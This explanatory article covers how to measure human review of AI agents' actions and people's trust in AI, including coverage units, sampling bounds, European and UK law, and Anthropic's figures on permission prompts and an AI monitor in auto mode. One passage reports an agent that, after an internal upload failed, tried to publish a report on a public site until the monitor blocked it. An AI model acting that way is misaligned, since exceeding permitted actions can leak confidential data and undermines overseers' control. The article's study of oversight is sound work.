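# Measuring human review of AI decisions and human trust in AI systems

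## What do oversight coverage and trust mean?

Human oversight of AI means monitoring an AI system and stepping in when it goes wrong. Oversight coverage is the share of the system's decisions or actions that a person reviews. Trust in an AI system is a person's attitude that the system will serve their goals in situations where its errors could harm them. Researchers measure coverage from records of who reviewed what, and they usually measure trust by asking people about it.

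Oversight coverage and trust belong together because nobody can check everything. In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how people use automatic systems, Lee and See (2004) describe trust as a substitute for supervision once direct observation becomes impractical. This is now a daily matter because newer AI systems run programs and change files themselves, while a chatbot returns text that its user has to apply by hand. The AI company Anthropic warned in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) that these newer systems act with less human oversight and so have more room to misread what their users want.

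### A developer and her coding agent

A developer has to fix a web shop's checkout, which applies some discount codes twice. She opens Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, and describes the problem. Claude Code is an agent, which Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Each use of a tool, such as opening a file or running the shop's tests, is a tool call. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that the agent gathers information, acts and then verifies the result. It may repeat this loop many times before it reports back.

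Suppose the repair takes forty tool calls. The agent reads files in twenty-five of them, edits files in eight, runs commands in six, and sends the finished change to the company's shared code store in the last one. A setting determines how many of these calls the developer sees in advance, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists the options. In manual mode, the agent reads files freely but pauses before most actions that edit a file, run a command or reach the network. At each pause she gets a permission prompt, which is a request to approve the action. She would answer up to fifteen prompts, and the twenty-five reads would go ahead without her approval. A looser setting also allows edits without a prompt, which suits people who would rather read all the changed lines together at the end.

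Auto mode removes most of the prompts. Instead, a second model checks the agent's actions before they run and blocks those that go beyond the request, touch unfamiliar infrastructure, or seem to follow from hostile text the agent has read. This second model is an AI monitor, which is an automated system, usually a language model, that checks another model's actions and flags or blocks some of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which an upload of a report to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The monitor blocked the attempt, and the program asked the user what to do next. Since August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode, so unless developers on those plans change the setting, a model now does the checking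 they used to do. The prompts return if the monitor blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session.

Whichever mode she picks, the session leaves a transcript, the full record of its messages and tool calls. She can read it that evening, and so can her employer's security team a month later.

### Before, during and after the action

The developer has three ways to oversee the agent, and they differ mainly in when she looks.

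A human reviewer can approve each action before the agent takes it. This is the only form of review that stops a harmful action before it has any effect, but it interrupts the reviewer. She also judges each step by itself, often before she can tell what the agent is working toward.

Or she can let the agent run, follow its work on the screen and interrupt when something looks wrong. That requires her to notice the mistake and react before it does damage. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, argue that some systems run too fast for this. They see a deeper difficulty with generated code. Even the people who build a complex program often do not understand what a given change to it will do, so watching the changes in real time tells them little. Watching is also hard to measure. The transcript records her interruptions, but if she never interrupts, it does not show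 whether she was reading closely or away from the screen.

A reviewer who checks an agent's work afterwards can see the whole job at once and choose whether to read all of it or a sample. She can still undo an edit to a file at that point, but she cannot recall an email that the agent has already sent to a customer.

Lawyers and engineers have their own names for these arrangements. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports on a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. In its legal overview, a person who approves an AI system's output is "in the loop", and one who monitors the system and can intervene is "on the loop". The overview also includes a third kind of involvement, in which a person examines an output after someone contests it. According to the overview, the European Union's AI Act defines human oversight more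 narrowly. For high-risk systems, oversight must take place while the system is in use, and the person in charge must be able to stop the system or override its output, so reading transcripts a month later would not qualify.

Manheim and Homewood use "control" for operational measures that act before or during an action, and "oversight" for examination afterward and for the work of management and governance. By their definitions, a developer who answers permission prompts is exercising control. This distinction helps in deciding what a safeguard can prevent. A wider sense of oversight that includes both is better for measuring how much of an agent's work people look at, since a developer can look at every change whether she approves it beforehand or reads it afterward. Anyone reporting a coverage figure should still specify which form of oversight it counts, because only approval beforehand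 guarantees her a chance to stop the action.

### Review, coverage and reliability

Review is a person's examination of an AI output or action, with the power to reject or change it. The AI monitor's check is not review, because no person examines anything. A standing permission is not review either. If the developer tells the program never to ask again about running tests, her decision covers every later test run, but she examines none of them. Manheim and Homewood describe an arrangement in which an organisation includes a human "to check a box" in a process that was never built to respect that person's judgment. This is not review because the person lacks the power to reject or change what the AI does.

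Oversight coverage is the share of an AI system's decisions or actions, counted in a stated unit, that a person reviews. The same work can have different coverage depending on the unit. If the developer examines only the action behind each of her fifteen prompts, she has reviewed fifteen of forty tool calls. If she also reads the finished repair before it goes live, and the unit is the finished job, her coverage is one out of one.

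Reliability is how often an agent's outputs are correct or acceptable on a stated set of tasks. It is a property of the agent, not the reviewer. The tasks must be stated because an agent that almost never fails at renaming a variable may fail often at tax rules. Reliability is a rate over many outputs, so it can help the developer decide how much to worry about the discount repair, but it can't show whether that repair is correct.

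### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Researchers have spent decades distinguishing trust from use and from dependability, three ideas that people conflate in everyday speech. This work began with trust between people.

Most later work builds on a definition from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to the actions of another, based on the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the trusting party, whether or not the trusting party can monitor or control them. A manager who is ready to hand an important account to an employee already trusts the employee, but takes no risk until she hands it over. In the model, a person compares their trust with the risk they perceive in the situation, and acts if the trust is greater, so the same level of trust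 can produce different behaviour. For example, a developer may let an AI agent work freely on a prototype but keep it away from the payment database, even though her opinion of it hasn't changed.

Mayer and colleagues also distinguish trust from the qualities that make a person trustworthy, which they list as ability, benevolence (wanting to do good to the person who trusts) and integrity (keeping to principles which that person accepts). Ability is specific to a domain, so a question about whether you trust someone is incomplete unless it specifies what you would trust them to do.

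It is less clear whether this account of trust applies to software, because Mayer and colleagues restrict their definition to a party whom the truster perceives as acting with a will of its own. They write that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. Lee and See wrote about automation and dropped the restriction. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a person or a machine, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They also restate the grounds for trust in terms that fit a machine: its performance (what it does), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it), which correspond roughly to ability, integrity and benevolence. The developer could trust her agent because its last ten repairs held up, but she could also trust it for reasons other than its past results,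 because its method makes sense to her or because she believes its makers built it for work like hers.

The two definitions also place trust at different stages between belief and behaviour. Lee and See use a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They treat trust as an attitude, whereas willingness, in the sense of Mayer and colleagues, is closer to an intention. Wisniewski and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car's navigation system. The driver's view that the system is likely to get her there on time is an attitude, and her willingness to follow the route it suggests is an intention. The difference matters when writing a questionnaire, because a person can agree with only one of "this system is dependable" and "I would let this system decide".

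Reliance means acting on a system's output, whatever one's attitude to it. Lee and See separate it from trust because workload, time pressure and a person's confidence in their own skill also affect whether they use a machine. A researcher who defines trust as use cannot tell these influences from trust itself. Researchers still use the terms differently, though. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of studies of people who make decisions with AI advice, note that some researchers measure "perceived trust" by asking people and others measure "demonstrated trust" by watching what they do. Demonstrated trust is close to what Lee and See call reliance, so two studies of "trust" may have measured different things.

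Trustworthiness is a property of the system. Lee and See equate it with the automation's actual capabilities. The easiest part to measure is reliability on a stated set of tasks.

Trust and reliance usually move together, but either can be high while the other is low. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic system and intend to use it, but have no time to engage it or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. The developer shows the same high trust and low reliance when she is certain that the agent could correct a misspelt button but corrects it herself because typing the request would take longer. A colleague of hers who had inherited a program in a language he couldn't read would show low trust and high reliance if he thought the agent careless but installed what it wrote because the repair was due that night and nobody else in the office knew the language. Mayer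 and colleagues note that people may cooperate with someone they don't trust when they lack alternatives, and Raees and Papangelis make the same point about AI systems.

### Why neither measure suffices alone

A coverage figure counts the occasions on which a person was supposed to examine something, whether or not they paid attention. If the developer approves her fifteen prompts in fifteen seconds while reading her email, the log will look the same as if she had studied each command. Anthropic suspects that many of its own users do approve prompts by reflex, and gives this as one reason for moving to auto mode. Reviewers also need more than attention. Langer and colleagues list four conditions for effective oversight: access to the relevant facts, the power to change the outcome, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A developer may approve a faulty command because she is tired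 or because she does not understand it. Raising coverage helps more in the first case, since, as Manheim and Homewood observe, further review can make up for a reviewer's slips but not for missing understanding. To learn whether review works, one has to measure the detection rate, which is the share of faulty items shown to reviewers that they reject.

Trust has the opposite gap, because it describes the person, who may be wrong about the machine. Lee and See give examples of both too much trust and too little. Pilots who trusted the autopilot of their Airbus A320 did not take over as it flew them into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for a day before it ran aground. Operators in paper mills, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their potential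 benefit. A survey could have accurately recorded high trust on the ship and low trust in the mills without showing whether either was warranted. That depends on trust calibration, which is how well a person's trust matches the system's reliability.

Neither oversight coverage nor trust can be reliably inferred from the other. Mayer and colleagues come close to suggesting otherwise, because they treat monitoring as a sign that someone is *not* taking a risk on the other party, which a researcher should count in reverse when measuring risk-taking. By that logic, a developer who reviews little of her agent's work relies on it a lot. That is a fair description of her behaviour, but much weaker evidence of her trust. She may review little because she admires the agent, because she has a deadline, or because the agent runs in an isolated test environment where it can break nothing of value. A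 colleague who reviews every line may also think highly of the agent but work for a bank that requires the review.

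## How is the share of AI decisions that people review calculated?

Oversight coverage is a fraction:

coverage = reviewed items ÷ all items

The share is the number of items people reviewed divided by the total number of items, so it depends on what counts as an item and what counts as reviewing one. Changing these definitions can move the result from 5% to 100% even when people do the same work. Both counts must also refer to the same set of items. If a security team reads last month's transcripts this week, those sessions belong in last month's figure.

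### Choosing the unit

Suppose the developer's company uses coding agents throughout its engineering team. In one week, the agents make 40,000 tool calls in 1,000 sessions. Those sessions produce 400 code changes, each a set of edits that a person can accept or reject as a whole. The company bundles the changes into 5 releases, and each release is a final decision about what customers will use. That week, people examine 2,000 tool calls, 100 sessions, 360 code changes and all 5 releases.

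| Unit | Total | Reviewed | Coverage | What a reviewer at this level may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | 40,000 | 2,000 | 5% | Whether the steps add up to a sound result |
| Session | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | Single calls, if the reader skims |
| Code change | 400 | 360 | 90% | Whatever the agent did besides editing code |
| Release | 5 | 5 | 100% | Details of the 80 or so changes inside it |

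All four percentages are correct, so a company that publishes only one of them can choose how careful it looks.

The right unit to count is the one in which the feared harm would happen, such as a code change or a tool call. A faulty discount rule reaches customers through a code change, and a person who reads the change has a fair chance of finding the fault. An agent that uploads a confidential file to a public website does so in a tool call, which does not change the code, so reviewing 90 per cent of code changes does not protect against such leaks.

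*Article 14 at runtime*, a forum post that promotes an open-source oversight tool, argues for the single action as the unit. Its example is an agent with permission to read, export and delete data. Each call looks harmless alone, but together they form a typical pattern of data theft. The example supports counting by session at least as well, since a person who approved the three calls one at a time might see nothing wrong. In a reply to the post, Remy Wehrung compares agents with banks, where supervision does not involve reviewing every employee's keystrokes. The comparison is useful because choosing a finer unit can drive coverage towards zero without changing how well people oversee the work. The post also asks whether auditors want figures per action, per session or per day, and describes this as the largest uncertainty among organisations that use such agents.

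After choosing a unit, one must also decide which items to include in the total. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes a model's output from an agent's decision and from the agent's action. If a model drafts three commands and the agent selects and runs one, counting drafts adds two commands to the denominator that had no effect. Calls that only read files raise a similar problem. The developer who answered fifteen prompts in a session of forty calls reviewed 37.5% of all calls, but 100% of the calls that were not file reads. Excluding file reads is misleading if the agent can open secret files, such as a list of passwords, but is otherwise reasonable.

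The result also depends on whether the calculation pools all calls or averages the percentages from each session. If people review all 10 calls in one session and none of the 390 calls in another, pooling gives 10 out of 400, or 2.5%, while averaging the two sessions' percentages gives 50%. The pooled figure is the share of all calls that people reviewed. The average describes a typical session and gives short, easy sessions as much influence as long ones.

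### Grades of review

The numerator depends on how much work counts as review. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose ways to track how far AI companies automate their own research and development. They warn that companies may define human review differently, from a quick glance to a detailed audit, which would make their figures hard to compare.

No standard scale exists for how thoroughly people review AI decisions, but four grades cover most of what reviewers do. The lightest is to glance at the agent's summary of its work. If the summary leaves out a failed test, the reviewer can't tell. The second is to read the work itself, such as the changed lines of code or the exact command. The third is to check the work against something outside it, by running the tests, opening the document that the agent cited, or listing the files that a command would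 delete. The fourth and most demanding is to redo the work without looking at the agent's answer and then compare the two.

A company can report coverage separately for each grade. Suppose people at least read the summary of 360 of the 400 code changes, read every changed line of 240, ran their own tests on 60 and independently rewrote 4. Coverage is then 90%, 60%, 15% or 1%, depending on the minimum grade that counts as review. Someone who sees only the 90% figure would probably assume that people had read the code in those changes.

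The figures for the example week suggest that there are grades of review. People reviewed 100 sessions but only 2,000 tool calls. Sessions average 40 calls, so 100 sessions of ordinary length contain about 4,000. Unless the reviewed sessions were unusually short, the reviewers cannot have examined every call in them.

Chan and colleagues also want companies to record how much AI systems helped with each review. This matters more as the volume grows, because a person who reads an AI monitor's summary of a transcript has examined only the summary and depends on the monitor to have picked out what was important.

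### Weighting by risk

Plain coverage treats the deletion of a customer database like the opening of a text file. Risk-weighted coverage gives each item a weight that reflects how much harm a fault in it could do:

risk-weighted coverage = sum of the weights of reviewed items ÷ sum of the weights of all items

Suppose 400 of the week's 40,000 tool calls are irreversible, such as payments, deletions and messages to customers. If each of these has a weight of 100 and each of the other 39,600 calls has a weight of 1, the weights add up to 40,000 for the irreversible calls and 39,600 for the rest, or 79,600 in all.

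If the team reviews all 400 irreversible calls and 1,600 others, the weights of the reviewed calls add up to 41,600 out of 79,600, so risk-weighted coverage is 52%. If it reviews 2,000 routine calls instead, the weights add up to only 2,000, and risk-weighted coverage is 2.5%. Plain coverage is 5% in both cases. Choosing 2,000 calls at random would give risk-weighted coverage of about 5% on average, because the sample would include only about 20 of the 400 irreversible calls.

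The weakness of this measure is that someone has to invent the weights. A weight of 100 assumes that leaving one irreversible call unreviewed is as bad as leaving 100 routine calls unreviewed. With a weight of 10, the careful plan would score 13% instead of 52%, and with a weight of 1,000 it would score 91%. A team could therefore improve its score by raising the weights of whatever it already reviews. Fixing the weights before the week begins and publishing them with the result makes that harder. The weights are more useful for comparing two review plans in the same company, because the plan that reviews the irreversible calls scores higher with all three weights.

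### What a sample supports

People who review a small share of the work can still learn something about the rest of it, provided that they choose the items at random. Suppose a share *p* of all tool calls is faulty. The chance that *n* randomly chosen calls are all sound is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Any higher fault rate would have produced at least one faulty call in more than 95% of such samples. Solving for *p* gives

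95% upper bound on the fault rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the team samples 2,000 calls and finds no fault, the bound is 0.15%, or about 60 faulty calls in the week's 40,000. Reviewing 5% of the calls therefore gives the team fairly strong evidence about all of them.

The bound holds only if reviewers recognise every fault they see. If they notice half of the faults, the bound doubles to 0.3%, or about 120 calls. Finding out what reviewers miss takes a separate test, such as planting known faults, called seeded errors, among the real items.

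The team also learns little about a rare kind of action from a low overall rate. The sample of 2,000 would include about 20 of the 400 irreversible calls. Even if all 20 were sound, the fault rate among irreversible calls could be up to about 14%, or about 56 bad payments, deletions or messages. The team can avoid this by reviewing all 400 irreversible calls and drawing the other 1,600 at random from the routine ones. There is then no sampling uncertainty about the irreversible calls, and if the routine sample is clean, the upper bound on the fault rate for routine calls is about 0.19%. This plan also has the 52% risk-weighted coverage calculated above.

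The team must also draw each call separately, because an agent that misreads its instructions may repeat the mistake throughout a session. Reading 50 whole sessions is easier than reading 2,000 scattered calls. Those sessions contain about 2,000 calls, but the safer calculation uses a sample size of 50. If none of the 50 sessions contains a fault, the upper bound on the share of sessions with a fault is about 6%.

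Reviewing only flagged items doesn't show how common faults are among all decisions. Suppose an AI monitor flags 2,000 of 40,000 calls, and people review all the flagged calls and find nothing wrong. They still know nothing about the 38,000 calls that the monitor passed. If the monitor cannot recognise a certain kind of fault, reviewing its flags will never reveal that kind. People make the opposite mistake if they find that half of the flagged calls are faulty and conclude that half of all calls are.

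Random selection matters even when people review most decisions. Suppose people reviewed 360 of the 400 code changes and found no faults. If they chose the 40 they skipped at random, the team could be 95% confident that at most one of the 400 was faulty, because two faulty changes would both be skipped less than 1% of the time. But if they skipped the 40 changes that engineers were in a hurry to release, all 40 could be faulty.

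### Oversight demand, capacity and the gap

The share of AI decisions that people review does not measure how much review the work needs. Chan and colleagues define terms for discussing that need. They say people have oversight of AI research and development to the extent that they understand the process and exercise informed control over it, for example by checking AI-generated work for errors. Oversight demand is how much oversight the process needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to provide it, including expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. Achieved oversight is the oversight people actually provide, and the oversight gap is demand minus achieved oversight.

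Oversight capacity and achieved oversight can differ because a company may have skilled reviewers but decide not to use them, whether to save money or through negligence. Coverage comes closest to measuring achieved oversight, but it doesn't measure whether reviewers understand what they see.

Automation can narrow or widen the gap. Chan and colleagues expect that researchers who no longer write routine code could spend more time on review, and that agents' detailed logs make their work easier to audit than a person's. More capable systems may also make fewer errors. But agents produce more work per hour than people do, researchers who stop writing code may lose the knowledge they need to find errors in it, and companies may cut the staff who would have reviewed the work. Faster progress could also make each decision more consequential.

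The example week shows why demand has to be considered separately. If the agents' output doubles to 80,000 calls and people still review 2,000, coverage falls from 5% to 2.5%, even though nobody is working less carefully. If output stays at 40,000 but the agents make twice as many errors, the gap widens while coverage stays at 5%.

The gap between demand for oversight and the oversight achieved is hard to calculate because the two have no common unit. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about how much cost or delay to accept for more safety, so they track changes in demand instead of its absolute level. Their framework can provide evidence of whether the gap is growing, but not a figure such as "a gap of 30%".

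One paper proposes fourteen metrics for AI companies to collect. It identifies three as the easiest starting points for tracking how automation affects oversight: a survey about high-stakes decisions, a record of how researchers spend their time, and a list of AI permissions.

The survey covers decisions such as whether to launch a training run, how to divide computing power among teams and whether to deploy a model. Staff report whether an AI system proposed the options, supplied analysis, drafted the documents or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. They also rate how crucial the AI system was and describe how they oversaw it. Companies could add these questions to the forms people already complete when signing off major decisions. The answers are subjective, and researchers may understate AI's role to protect their own reputations. An advantage of the survey is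 that its denominator includes only a short list of important decisions, whereas a coverage figure for tool calls would include many trivial ones.

Chan and colleagues suggest measuring reviewers' time with software that classifies the activity on a researcher's screen and reports the share of the day spent on each kind of work, including reviewing AI output. Spending more time doesn't guarantee a better review, and the software cannot measure how hard someone is thinking. It also raises privacy concerns. But dividing time by the number of reviews gives a useful check on any coverage figure. If the team spent ten hours reviewing its 2,000 tool calls, it spent an average of 18 seconds on each. That may be ample for a command that runs the tests, but it is very little for a change to the payment system.

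A permission list sets out which actions AI systems may take and what human approval each one needs, if any. Combined with a count of the actions, it gives the share that people would review if everyone followed the company's rules. Chan and colleagues caution that practice may differ, because managers may grant exceptions freely and people may approve without looking. Comparing the rules with the logs is therefore more informative than the rules alone. If the rules require approval for 3,000 of the week's calls and the logs show 2,000 approvals, a third of the required reviews are missing.

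This is a proposal and has no results. The companies would collect most of the data themselves and could understate how much they have automated, so Chan and colleagues recommend that outside organisations help verify the data.

### What counts as review in law

European law on automated decisions also has to define human involvement, but it doesn't set a percentage. The oldest rule now in use is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* reproduces the text, which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit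 consent.

The unit is thus one significant decision about one person. Article 22 does not specify how much human work makes a decision more than "solely" automated, so regulators have had to. In 2019 the UK's data protection regulator, then called the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), summarised guidance under which reviewers must take an active part and have the authority and competence to go against the system's recommendation. They must weigh the recommendation, consider all the available input data and take other factors into account. Glancing at a summary would not be enough. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) also reports the regulator's warning that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs. An organisation could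 then log a human approval for every decision and still have legal coverage of zero. Frequent agreement does not prove that reviewers failed to assess the outputs, since a very accurate system would give honest reviewers little to reject. An organisation therefore needs evidence of how its reviewers reached their conclusions.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about 825 million euros for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists Article 22 among the legal grounds. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered the years 2018 to 2022. Uber's systems could suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and persistently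 low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have reviewed these decisions first. Uber said that it would appeal. On Verdier's reading, reviewing a random sample of deactivations would not have been enough, even if it gave a good estimate of the error rate, because each driver individually has the right under Article 22.

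Article 22 still applies in the European Union, but the UK has replaced it with provisions in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* that have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Judging whether involvement is meaningful requires considering, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. The Act permits many decisions of this kind, with tighter limits where they involve sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about solely automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British company can therefore comply in many cases without any review beforehand, as long as a person intervenes when someone asks.

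The same part of the Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision that an official could have reviewed but didn't would therefore seem not to count as entirely automated. For other organisations, ministers may make regulations that define which cases have meaningful human involvement.

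The details remain unsettled. The ICO opened a consultation on draft guidance in March 2026, and its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) found evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The ICO has since become the Information Commission, whose *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still described the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

The EU's AI Act takes a different approach in Article 14, which covers high-risk systems, such as some of those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine (European Commission, *Article 14*, as amended in July 2026). Providers must design these systems so that the people in charge can understand their limits, interpret their output, stop or override them, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. In Chan and colleagues' terms, these are mostly requirements for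 oversight capacity. Article 14 sets no general share of outputs that a person must examine, but it requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

The exception is remote biometric identification, which is recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces. An organisation may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule therefore requires review of 100% of the identifications that lead to action. The denominator excludes matches that nobody acts on, and an identification that only one person has checked does not count as reviewed. The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate, so it may not cover some of the most consequential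 uses.

None of Article 14 applies yet. The 2026 amendments postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including biometric ones, to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Rules for AI built into regulated products follow on 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. One reason for the delay was that technical standards were late, and by October the European standards bodies had published only one, on quality management. It is also undecided how an inspector would test human oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from a simple checklist to costly experiments on whether the oversight works.

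## How much AI work do people review today?

Most published figures on human review of AI agents come from Anthropic, which can study its customers' agents as well as its own. People are involved in 73% of an agent's tool calls or read roughly one transcript in a million, depending on what the company or its critics count.

### Tool calls by Anthropic's customers

The 73% figure comes from a study of agent autonomy that Anthropic published in February 2026. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the interface other firms use to build its models into their products. It estimated that 73% of the calls had a human in the loop in some way, and that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.

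Because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the calls, they had Claude, Anthropic's language model, classify each call from its context, including the agent's instructions and the conversation so far. In their manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. Many transcripts contain text by a person who isn't steering the agent, such as a user's message that the agent is moderating. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds.

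The 73% figure could also understate human review. An agent that looks autonomous from the API may be drafting letters that a clerk reads before mailing them, and Anthropic can't see that step. The figure is an upper bound only on the human involvement visible around a call, so the share of work that somebody eventually checks could be higher or lower. Being in the loop "in some way" is also a looser standard than review, since a person can talk with an agent without examining the action it is about to take.

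The researchers sampled individual calls, so long jobs weigh heavily in the result. A coding session with 200 edits counts as much as 200 customer enquiries that need one call each, and software engineering made up nearly half of the sample. Anthropic cannot reliably link API calls into sessions, so it has no equivalent figure per session. It also cannot always distinguish real work from tests. About 0.8% of the actions, or some 8,000 calls, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Prior approval matters most for these actions, but the headline figures include no separate rate of human involvement for them.

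Human involvement fell as tasks became harder, from 87% of calls in the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% in highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic says this is probably because approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds, and because complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. People therefore seem to be involved less often in the work where mistakes are hardest to spot. The size of the difference is uncertain because Claude may overestimate human involvement more for one kind of task than for the other.

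### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code. This part of the study covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which runs every action without manual approval, in roughly 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Interruptions also rose with experience. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds.

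Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise agents, but in a different way. Newcomers approve each action before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent act without approving each step and intervene while it works if it needs redirecting.

That reading is plausible, but an interruption is weak evidence of careful watching, because a user who stops an agent that has hung may not have read anything it wrote. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had received enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their minds about what they wanted (5%).

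The other 91% of turns are even harder to interpret, because the lack of an interruption doesn't show whether anyone was watching. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. It also notes that Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so part of the rise in auto-approval may come from users eventually changing that setting.

The comparison between new and experienced users also doesn't establish how much any one person's habits changed. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared had averaged about five a day since signing up, and such heavy users may have wanted less supervision from the start. People who disliked the program and left early never reached 750 sessions.

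Some human involvement starts when the agent asks a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation before acting. These questions show people decisions they might not have noticed, but the agent chooses which decisions to raise and won't ask about a mistake it doesn't recognise.

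Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because the agent needed less help, so a drop in interventions doesn't by itself show that people are neglecting review.

### From user approval to an AI monitor

By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had either used the mode that bypasses permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer), according to Anthropic's announcement of its new default setting. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

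The 62% figure measures how many people have ever loosened the controls, so it includes a user who clicked "don't ask again" once for a harmless command. The 25% figure is closer to a measure of coverage because it counts sessions. But users did not necessarily approve the actions in the other 75% of sessions, since standing permissions let many commands through there too. Almost half of active users of the command-line version (49.5%) had written a rule that allowed some shell commands in advance, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules allowed everything run through a programming language such as Python. Anthropic regards such a rule as practically equivalent to allowing any command, because a short program can delete files or send data just as a command can.

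Auto mode, in which an AI monitor replaces most prompts, became the default for individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. Enterprise customers and people using Claude Code through cloud providers still had to opt in, though Anthropic planned to change their default within about a month. In October, it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps, extending the change beyond programming. Anthropic justifies the change with evidence that people approve nearly every prompt, and with an experiment in which people missed most of the dangerous commands that researchers planted.

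The new default can reduce human coverage while increasing the total amount of checking, and its effect depends on what a user did before. The developer who used to answer fifteen prompts in a session of forty tool calls now answers few or none, so her coverage of single calls falls from 37.5% to nearly zero. A colleague who bypassed every prompt already had no coverage, so if he accepts auto mode, a monitor will check actions that nobody checked before. Auto mode also sets aside the broadest standing permissions, including those for whole programming languages, so the monitor checks commands that would previously have run unchecked. Users who have set a different default can keep it.

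The monitor also creates some work for people. At Gusto, a payroll software company, it has blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer approach and sometimes asks the user, so people hear about only some of these cases. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to systems that customers use.

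### Review of finished code

Companies that stop approving individual commands often review the finished code instead. Anthropic describes a team at Adobe whose agents build and check pricing and promotional web pages, then give engineers a finished pull request, which is a proposed code change for someone to accept or reject. The self-driving vehicle company Nuro runs research agents overnight and has pull requests ready for review by morning. If Nuro's engineers read every pull request, their coverage is 100% when measured by code changes, even though they approved none of the overnight tool calls. Anthropic presents both companies as satisfied customers and does not report how many pull requests their engineers read closely or reject.

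The amount of code awaiting review is growing. Among Anthropic's team and enterprise customers, people who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. Some of them may have been more productive to begin with, but if auto mode caused the whole difference, their reviewers would have to read about 25% more pull requests to keep reviewing the same share.

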